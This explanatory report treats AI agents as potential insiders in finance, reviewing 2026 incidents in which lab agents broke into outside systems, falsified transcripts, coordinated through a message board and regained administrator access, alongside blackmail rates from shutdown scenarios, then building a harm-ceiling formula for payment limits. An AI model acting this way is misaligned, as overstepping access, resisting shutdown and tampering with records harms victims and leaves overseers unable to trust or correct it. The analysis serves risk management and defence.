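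Trust is another part of the human pattern that applies to agents. People who have approved an agent's first 200 payments without finding a mistake may barely look at the next one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from checking everything to stepping in when something looked wrong. That may be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent, but it is riskier for payments because the money may be gone before anyone steps in.

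The third is knowledge of the organisation. A clerk may need years to learn which invoices the manager never reads. An agent with access to five years of invoices, approvals and emails could work this out on its first day.

Such knowledge can also outlast an agent. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. It rebuilt the service, but by 8 July agents were using it to reach the internet again. Some of these agents ran on a model that had trained while earlier agents were exchanging messages through the service. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Shutting down an agent is therefore not quite like dismissing an employee, because its successors may inherit what it learned.

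### Fewer witnesses and better records

Time to detection means the same thing for an agent as for a person, but detection happens differently. Tips from employees expose many human frauds, whereas an agent may have few colleagues who see what it does. Several of the usual warning signs, such as living beyond one's means or refusing to take vacations, also don't apply to an agent. Customers and suppliers can still complain about a missing payment.

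Other agents might report a problem, but an employer shouldn't count on it. In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, the alarms came from monitoring tools, not from other agents.

However, an employer can record every action an agent takes, and often the reasoning it writes out while working, whereas no company has such a record of its finance director. But a log shortens the time to detection only if someone reads it, and searching logs can be expensive. In October 2026, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Ordinary companies have far less data, but they also have less money and expertise to search it.

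Logs may not be entirely reliable either. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom work at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. They found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, though always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two findings may refer to different records, but an employer would be wise to keep logs where the agent can't change them.

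### Times to detection in the 2026 incidents

In 2026, several AI laboratories discovered that agents they were training or testing had entered outside systems without authorisation. These incidents offer some evidence of how long it takes to notice that an agent has exceeded its authority. They were not frauds, because the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks, such as finding an answer or passing a security test, and nobody used them for personal enrichment. The victims were also outsiders, not the agents' "employers".

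Four dates matter for each incident: when the agent entered the outside system (start), when someone noticed the intrusion (detection), when someone identified whose agent was responsible (attribution), and when the victim or the public found out (disclosure). Only the time from start to detection corresponds to the ACFE's duration.

| Incident | Start | Detection | Attribution | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
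| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face 16 July, OpenAI 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI by 12 August | By 12 August | To the government 10 September, to the public late September |
| Anthropic's three test incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 24 July | To the evaluation partner and affected organisations from 27 July, to the public 30 July |

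Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly. It cut off access on 13 July, four days after the first action its investigators traced and two days after the entry into its main systems, according to Dubach, a blogger who summarised the company's report. It announced the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack's scale probably made it easier to spot. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

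OpenAI took longer to realise what its own agents were doing. On 19 July, eight days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's main systems, OpenAI received an alert about separate activity on its own network. Staff connected the two incidents the next day because both companies were investigating the same stolen credentials.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken over the software service, but security tests resumed two days later. Counting from 26 May, OpenAI took about eight weeks to recognise the full problem.

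This resembles human cases in which colleagues notice warning signs long before anyone discovers the fraud. Detection depends on whether the person who sees an alert understands it and has the authority to act. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but the company built that monitoring after learning what to look for.

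The Medicare incident went unnoticed for longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance system and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened, after reviewing billions of past runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It waited another four weeks before emailing a public address at Services Australia, the agency responsible. Staff read the email the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September. An OpenAI executive later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have become known without this email.

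The intrusion itself apparently took about an hour, whereas the loss from most embezzlement keeps growing until someone finds out. When an agent completes the damage in one morning, discovering it after eight days instead of eight weeks does little to reduce the loss, although a faster response may help to recover money or prevent a repeat.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April and took between 12 and 16 weeks to detect. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

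A Google test incident in May involved the systems of three companies, according to a brief mention in bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. This Ukrainian news report doesn't give a detection date for the incident, so it can't be used to estimate how long detection takes.

These discoveries were connected. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while looking for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, the other incidents might have stayed hidden much longer.

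Later incidents suggest that OpenAI now detects problems faster. In autumn 2026 it alerted the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. California's attorney general sued the company in November over its safeguards. The complaint, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, alleges that OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes on 20 September but let it run for two more hours before staff intervened. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, time to detection understates how long an agent can do damage, so an employer should measure the time until someone stops it.

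### Why the incidents don't give a rate or a typical duration

All the detection times are much shorter than the 12-month median for human fraud, but this doesn't show that agents' misconduct comes to light sooner, because, as with first-year employees, there has been little time for anything to stay hidden. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, so it could not find an incident that had gone unnoticed for two years.

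The published cases are also only some of the incidents. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 public. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes one that OpenAI initially kept quiet, in which agents made over 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki starting in mid-May. The company argued that the incident was similar to others it had already disclosed. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the agents' pages in June, according to Fortune (2026).

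Nobody knows how many incidents remain to be found. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of possible cases. Many may be trivial or false alarms. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the first two laboratories' disclosures did not establish an industry pattern.

Anthropic's review provides the closest thing to a rate: six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At OpenAI, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the July tests joined the message board, or more than one in a hundred. These figures measure different behaviour under different conditions, and both come from security tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Neither predicts how often an agent that pays invoices would misuse its access.

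### Fear of punishment and collusion

Fear of discovery seems to keep most human thefts small, but an employer can't assume that it restrains an AI agent. Dismissal, prison and disgrace have no obvious equivalent for software, so an agent may have no reason to take a modest amount and wait.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident responded to the prospect of a check, but not as an embezzler would. Wijk and colleagues found that they looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they expected an automated scorer to read them and reject their answers. The scorer probably didn't carry out this check. OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers. Some agents also took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group, whereas a human accomplice would rarely agree to get caught so that strangers could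 learn from it.

An approval limit works the same way whether or not an agent fears discovery, as long as the agent can't change the limit. A surprise audit can still catch an agent's existing misconduct, but it may not discourage more. In Olken's study of Indonesian villages, the threat of an audit seemed to matter most, so its results are probably a poor guide to what audits would achieve with agents.

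Separation of duties also becomes less reliable when agents fill both roles. The earlier example, in which needing an accomplice made a fraud 50 times less likely, assumes that the two people decide independently. Two agents running on the same model may react to a situation in the same way, and then the second agent's approval would add almost no protection. Using two different models should help, but it is no guarantee. In the Hugging Face attack, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model used the same message board.

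### Testing models as simulated insiders

The incidents involved agents that exceeded their authority while trying to complete a task. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier tested whether models would deliberately harm their employer. They gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal in a fictional company and let them read and send emails without approval. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair.

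Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, every model leaked confidential documents to a competitor at least some of the time. Lynch and colleagues found that models could misbehave when they faced replacement or when the company's plans conflicted with their goal, but hardly ever did when neither was the case. Instructing the models not to do such things reduced the misconduct but did not end it.

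The main objection is that the scenarios were contrived. Real employees rarely learn from the same inbox that they will be dismissed and how they could prevent it. Lynch and colleagues accepted much of this criticism. They had deliberately left the models few harmless options, and they knew of no similar case in real use. The percentages therefore show that models can act this way under pressure, but they don't measure how often models would do so in an ordinary office.

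A related objection is that the models may have treated the scenario as fiction. The evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. This makes it less likely that the model was just role-playing, but it also means that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real work.

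In *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Anthropic reported that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in the original test. But two of those models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, were among the three that entered real companies' systems in Anthropic's security tests. A perfect score, like a job applicant's clean record, is useful evidence, but it covers only the behaviour that someone thought to test.

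Anthropic regards those incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour. Its instructions had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise. When signs emerged that the targets were real, Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing everything was simulated, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic considers this pattern encouraging but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

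Newer models don't always behave better. During one of OpenAI's training runs for the model that led the Hugging Face attack, agents became more likely to probe systems outside their task, partly because doing so sometimes earned them a reward. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of security test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's commercial products. An employer therefore needs to test the whole system it plans to use, because testing the model alone may overstate or understate the risk.

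### Whether to treat agents as insiders

Some researchers treat agents as a new kind of insider. The full title of *Agentic Misalignment* calls language models potential insider threats. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues design checks meant to hold even if a model tries to defeat them. The practical case for this approach is strong because an agent that pays invoices already has the passwords, so defences against outside hackers do little to stop it. Treating it as a possibly dishonest employee leads to familiar precautions such as narrow permissions, a second approver and independent records.

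The word "insider" can also mislead, mainly when people try to predict an agent's motives. Much of what employers know about insiders concerns debts, grievances, greed and fear, and looking for these in an agent would be a waste of time. Anthropic's models caused harm because of a false belief about where they were, which is closer to a serious mistake than to embezzlement. A payment limit still protects the company equally well whether the agent is dishonest, confused or tricked by someone else.

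Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the law and economics of agency, which deal with people who act on behalf of others, to AI agents. Kolt finds that many of the same problems arise. The agent may know things that the person it works for doesn't, it has discretion over how to carry out instructions, and it may not be loyal. He argues that the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with AI agents, because bonuses don't motivate software, its decisions may be hard to interpret, and it can act too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. He therefore calls for new technical and legal arrangements to make agents more visible and to settle who is liable for them.

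One reply is that the law can act on the companies behind an agent even if it can't punish the agent. California, for example, is seeking penalties of up to $2,500 from each OpenAI defendant for every violation it proves, as well as a court order to fix the problem. Such action gives a developer a reason to improve its safeguards but doesn't deter an agent that is already running. Monitoring may also work better than Kolt's argument suggests, because an employer can read an agent's written reasoning but not an employee's thoughts. The evidence from the 2026 incidents is mixed, because the laboratories had records detailed enough to reconstruct what happened, but for weeks or months nobody had drawn the right conclusions from them.

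Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), are more confident that ordinary safeguards will adapt. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did, with people keeping control of important decisions. They argue that companies can audit and monitor AI systems, shut them off automatically, and give each one only the access it needs. They also expect unreliable agents to fail in less important roles before anyone trusts them with more power, and argue that businesses have their own reasons to avoid expensive accidents.

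The response to the 2026 incidents partly supports this. Within months, OpenAI had restricted its agents' network access, extended its monitoring and started to notify victims sooner. None of these measures required a new theory of insiders. But they came after the breach, just as most organisations in the ACFE's survey changed their controls only after a fraud. OpenAI had also seen agents fail in less serious ways in May, June and early July, but did not stop the tests in time. Learning from failures is reasonable when each one is small enough to survive, but a company that gives an agent access to its whole treasury may not survive the first failure.

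## Calculating the harm ceiling of an agent with wide authority

An AI agent may have no reason to steal slowly or stop at a modest amount, so typical losses from human fraud are a poor guide to the most a company could lose through an agent. The company can instead calculate this harm ceiling from the agent's permissions, using three quantities. Reachable assets (A) are everything of value that the agent can move, commit or damage. The highest rate of loss (R) is the most the company could lose per day under the agent's current limits. The longest time to detection and shutdown (T) runs from the first harmful action until the agent can no longer act, including the time staff need to understand an alert and cut off access.

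An agent can't lose more than it can reach, or more than its rate allows in the time available. The ceiling is therefore the smaller of the two amounts:

harm ceiling = min(A, R × T)

Dividing the reachable assets by the rate gives the crossover time, which is how long the agent would need to lose everything within its reach:

crossover time = A / R

If staff would stop the agent before the crossover time, halving T halves the possible loss. If they would take longer, all the assets within the agent's reach could be gone before they act, so with a crossover time of five days, a company gains nothing by cutting detection from 60 days to 30. Unless it can stop the agent within five days, it has to narrow the agent's authority by putting fewer assets within reach or lowering the rate.

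### People and agents with access to $5 million

Suppose that an employee, an executive and an AI agent each have access to $5 million. The employee and the executive steal at the median monthly rates for their ranks in the ACFE's 2026 survey. The agent is allowed to make 100 payments a day of up to $10,000 each. The agent's figures throughout this example are assumptions.

| Who | Rate of loss | Crossover time |
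|---|---|---|
| Employee | $6,300 a month | 66 years |
| Owner/executive | $20,700 a month | 20 years |
| AI agent (assumed) | $1,000,000 a day | 5 days |

Almost every human fraud ends long before the crossover time, so typical human losses depend mainly on how long detection takes. The median fraud by an owner or executive lasts 23 months and costs less than a tenth of the $5 million. The agent could lose the whole sum in a working week, so a monthly review would leave all of it exposed.

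The human rates describe what people usually take, but the agent's rate is the most its limits allow. An executive who can send $5 million in one transfer has the same ceiling as the agent and a much shorter crossover time.

Reachable assets can also be larger than the balance on any given day. If the finance department tops an account up to $50,000 every morning, an agent that empties it daily can take $1.5 million in a month. The calculation should include all the money that would arrive before anyone stopped the agent.

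### How each control changes the ceiling

The company could limit the agent's total payments to $20,000 a day, review them every day instead of every month, or hold each payment for two days so that staff can still cancel it. With a delay of D days, the company loses only the payments that have become final by the time it stops the agent:

harm ceiling = min(A, R × (T − D)), or zero if D is at least as long as T

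| Controls (assumed) | Highest rate | Time to shutdown | Delay | Harm ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly review only | $1,000,000 a day | 30 days | None | $5,000,000 |
| One-day review | $1,000,000 a day | 1 day | None | $1,000,000 |
| Daily cap, monthly review | $20,000 a day | 30 days | None | $600,000 |
| Daily cap, one-day review | $20,000 a day | 1 day | None | $20,000 |
| Monthly review, two-day delay | $1,000,000 a day | 30 days | 2 days | $5,000,000 |
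| Daily cap, monthly review, two-day delay | $20,000 a day | 30 days | 2 days | $560,000 |
| One-day review, two-day delay | $1,000,000 a day | 1 day | 2 days | $0 |

The delay prevents almost none of the loss with a monthly review, because by the time anyone looks at the payments, staff can no longer cancel them. With a daily review it prevents the whole loss, even without a cap.

That zero assumes that reviewers recognise every bad payment. Suppose instead that each daily review has a 50% chance of exposing the problem and that there is no delay. Without a cap, the agent takes the full $5 million if the first four reviews all miss the problem, a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With the $20,000 cap, the chance that the problem goes undetected through seven reviews is under 1%, so the loss would very probably stay within $140,000. But reviewers may miss the same convincing false invoice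 every time, in which case the loss is limited only by the assets the agent can reach.

If a daily $20,000 cap resets at midnight, an agent could spend $20,000 just before midnight and $20,000 just after, so a reviewer at noon could find $40,000 missing.

### Several copies of one model

A company that wants to process more invoices can run more copies of its agent. If each copy has its own cap, the maximum daily spending grows with the number of copies. Eight copies with a daily cap of $20,000 each can spend $160,000 a day, or $4.8 million between monthly reviews, which is almost the entire $5 million. A single $20,000 daily cap shared by all the copies would keep the ceiling at $600,000. Dakota, a payment software supplier, applies the same reasoning to payees. A customer who lets an agent pay someone new must also set an overall limit, because each payee would otherwise add a separate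 budget.

The ceiling is the same whether the copies fail independently or from a shared cause, but a shared cause makes reaching it much more likely. Suppose each of the eight copies has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and a failure costs $600,000. The expected loss is $48,000 a year in either case. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more copies fail in the same year is only about 0.3%, and the chance that all eight do is negligible. If all eight fail together because of a faulty update or a misleading instruction in an email they all read, there is a 1% chance of losing $4.8 million in a year, a risk the company would badly underestimate if it assumed the failures were independent.

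Shared causes can also affect many companies at once. The Bank of England ran the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of their outside suppliers' systems, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Agents' failures can also coincide without any agreement between them. The same article describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that never communicated gradually learned to manipulate prices by reacting to one another.

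### Permissions that lead to more permissions

Adding up the accounts an agent can use today may understate its reachable assets, because some permissions can be used to obtain others. To find them all, an administrator can list the agent's current permissions, add any that these would let it obtain, and repeat the second step with the longer list until nothing new appears. The reachable assets are everything the final list covers.

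For example, an agent might be able to make payments from a $50,000 account and reset staff email passwords. If the treasurer approves transfers by email, the agent can reset the treasurer's password, log in and approve a transfer from the $5 million main account. Its reachable assets are then at least $5 million, although nobody gave it access to the main account. In the 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face, agents similarly turned a login for installing software into administrator access.

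Trust between systems has the same effect as a permission. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates this with a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses. Through the agent, the attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted account.

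The cap and the time to detection can change as well. A cap doesn't limit an agent that can edit it, and an agent that can delete logs may lengthen the time to detection. The five countries' agencies recommend keeping logs where agents can't write to them and barring agents from changing their own privileges. These rules make the calculation more reliable, but it is still an estimate, because an unknown software flaw can open a path that no administrator has listed.

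### Contracts and loans

An agent that can sign contracts or borrow money can lose more than the company owns, as traders and finance directors can. If C is the most it could commit beyond the assets held, the formula becomes

harm ceiling = min(A + C, R × T)

and R has to include commitments on the day the agent makes them, not on the day the company pays. Suppose that an agent may sign supply contracts worth up to $500,000 each, at most ten a day, and that nothing limits the total. A company with $5 million could owe that much after one day and $150 million after a month. A $20,000 cap on daily payments would not help, because signing a contract isn't a payment.

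The actual loss may be smaller. The company might resell the goods, pay a cancellation fee or argue in court that the contract doesn't bind it. If the company goes bankrupt, its suppliers and lenders bear part of the loss, so the total harm can exceed what the owners lose. A separate limit on the total value of open commitments would be safer than relying on any of these outcomes.

The FCA is mainly concerned about AI agents that start to make transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or take investment decisions at speed and scale, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026).

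### Harm that money doesn't measure

Approval limits on payments do not cap the harm from leaked data, damaged infrastructure or physical harm to people. A rule that stops payments above $10,000 does not stop an agent from emailing a customer database to a stranger, because sending the email costs almost nothing.

The formula can sometimes work in other units. Suppose a customer service agent can access 2 million customer records and copy 10,000 a minute. It could copy them all in 200 minutes, so even a daily review would be too slow. If the software lets it open only 100 records an hour, the crossover time rises to more than two years, and a daily review limits the leak to 2,400 records.

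The number of records leaked is still a poor measure of harm. Leaking the address of one person hiding from a violent partner may do more harm than leaking a thousand email addresses. A company could estimate the cost of fines and lost business in dollars, but this would measure the harm to the company, not to the people in the database. A company also cannot hold a leak for two days and then cancel it, because whoever receives the data can keep a copy.

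An agent with authority over infrastructure may do all the damage with a single command, so the crossover time is close to zero and faster detection can't lower the ceiling. The agent may also cause harm while doing what someone asked. In one example from the five countries' agencies, an agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates because they require a restart. In another, an agent that installs updates also deletes the firewall's logs because a malicious employee slipped that instruction into the request.

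Harm can be hard to undo even when no money is lost. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted news reports of a minor case in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't approved and the assistant couldn't reverse.

For such actions, the joint guidance relies on human approval in advance. It recommends classifying each action by its possible impact, its likelihood and whether anyone could reverse it. It also recommends that a person approve actions where mistakes could do serious harm, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.

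The fraud data measure how much people took from their employers, so they are not evidence for or against catastrophic risk from AI, such as a system disabling a power grid or killing many people. Multiplying the median fraud loss would not give a meaningful estimate of such harm. The ceiling calculation doesn't settle the question either, because it describes what an agent could do with given permissions, not how likely it is to do it.

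### How much authority firms give agents

Few financial firms let agents act alone on important matters. In the Bank of England's survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Most agents recommended actions that people decided on and carried out. Lewis Silkin reports that, even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers.

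These results may not apply to other industries, since financial firms face stricter rules than most. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also notes that its detailed findings describe the 105 firms that completed the full survey, not the whole sector. The firms reported on themselves, and a firm that counts an agent as advisory because an employee clicks "approve" may have delegated more than it realises if that employee rarely checks what they are approving.

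### Spending mandates

The most precise limits on agents' spending are in new payment systems for online shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification Google developed for payments by agents, lets the user either review and approve the final purchase or sign a mandate in advance that sets the conditions under which the agent can complete a purchase alone. The companies handling the payment check the purchase against these conditions with ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, not with a language model that the agent might persuade.

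AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions a user can set, and several correspond to parts of the ceiling formula.

| Condition | What it limits | Part of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Total spending under the mandate | Reachable assets |
| Amount range and recurrence | Size and frequency of payments | Highest rate |
| Expiry time | How long the mandate is valid | Time to shutdown |
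| Allowed payees | Who can receive the money | Reachable assets, indirectly |

The AP2 specification's example lets an agent spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour. Unlike monitoring, an expiry time ends the agent's authority even if nobody notices a problem. AP2 recommends making the expiry time as short as the task allows.

A mandate for repeated purchases also needs a budget, and someone has to keep a running total of what the agent has spent. The current version doesn't cover agents that pass a mandate on to other agents. It deals with purchases, not a company's contracts or bank transfers.

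AP2 is not yet a finished standard. Google has given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login standards, which is reviewing it alongside a related system from Mastercard. Banks may also lack the information to enforce such limits. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

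Existing payment methods can let people reverse mistakes. In September 2026, as part of an FCA programme, the payment company GoCardless tested an agent that helped people set up Direct Debit donations to a British charity. Donors confirmed the payments themselves. *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (GoCardless, 2026) points out that payers can cancel at any time and that the Direct Debit Guarantee entitles them to a refund for payments taken in error. GoCardless sells this service, so its conclusion that such payments suit agents best needs independent support.

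### Official guidance on identity and access

The main principle in official guidance is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The joint guidance advises organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Each agent should have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, so that a company can tell which agent did what and block one without blocking the rest.

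The agencies also recommend temporary credentials that expire when a job ends and a new permission check for every request, both of which affect how quickly a company can stop an agent. If a login stays valid for 12 hours and the payment system checks it only once, the agent in the earlier example could spend another $500,000 after staff had withdrawn its access.

For decisions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, adding a human only when the stakes are high. This recommendation looks weaker than the others because it may offer little protection if the agents all run on the same model. The guidance also doesn't measure how much any of its recommendations reduces losses.

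Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent that is useful because it works out for itself what to do. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies and researchers how to set an agent's minimum access when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. The draft proposes a project to apply existing identity standards, rather than create a new one, to agents inside organisations. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

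### What tight limits cost

A tight limit reduces the work that the agent can do unaided. Suppose the company in the example pays 100 invoices a day, of which 90 average $200 and ten average $8,000. Under a $20,000 daily cap, the agent can pay the 90 small invoices, which total $18,000, and staff have to approve the other ten. Approving them at six minutes each takes an hour a day. If all 100 invoices were for $1,000, the agent could pay only 20 of them, and staff would spend eight hours a day on the rest.

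The company can compare this cost with the reduction in the ceiling. At $50 an hour for staff time and 250 working days a year, the approvals cost $12,500 a year in the first case and $100,000 in the second. With a monthly review, the cap lowers the ceiling by $4.4 million, from $5 million to $600,000. The cap pays for itself on average if the yearly chance of a worst-case failure is above about 0.3% in the first case or 2.3% in the second. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, but a company that couldn't survive a $5 million loss has good reason to accept the cap even if the chance is lower.

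Other controls have less visible drawbacks. A two-day delay may cause the employer to miss a discount or pay a supplier late. People who are asked for approval too often can also start approving without checking, so an employer may be better protected by 10 careful reviews a day than by 80 hurried ones.

The joint guidance recommends starting with little access and extending it as experience grows. This makes tight limits less of a burden over time, and early failures are more likely to be small. But each extension raises the ceiling, however well the agent has behaved. A year of correct $200 payments is decent evidence that the next $200 payment will be correct, but much weaker evidence about what the agent would do with access to $5 million. Before raising a limit, the company should recalculate the ceiling and decide whether it could bear the loss if the agent's record proved misleading.
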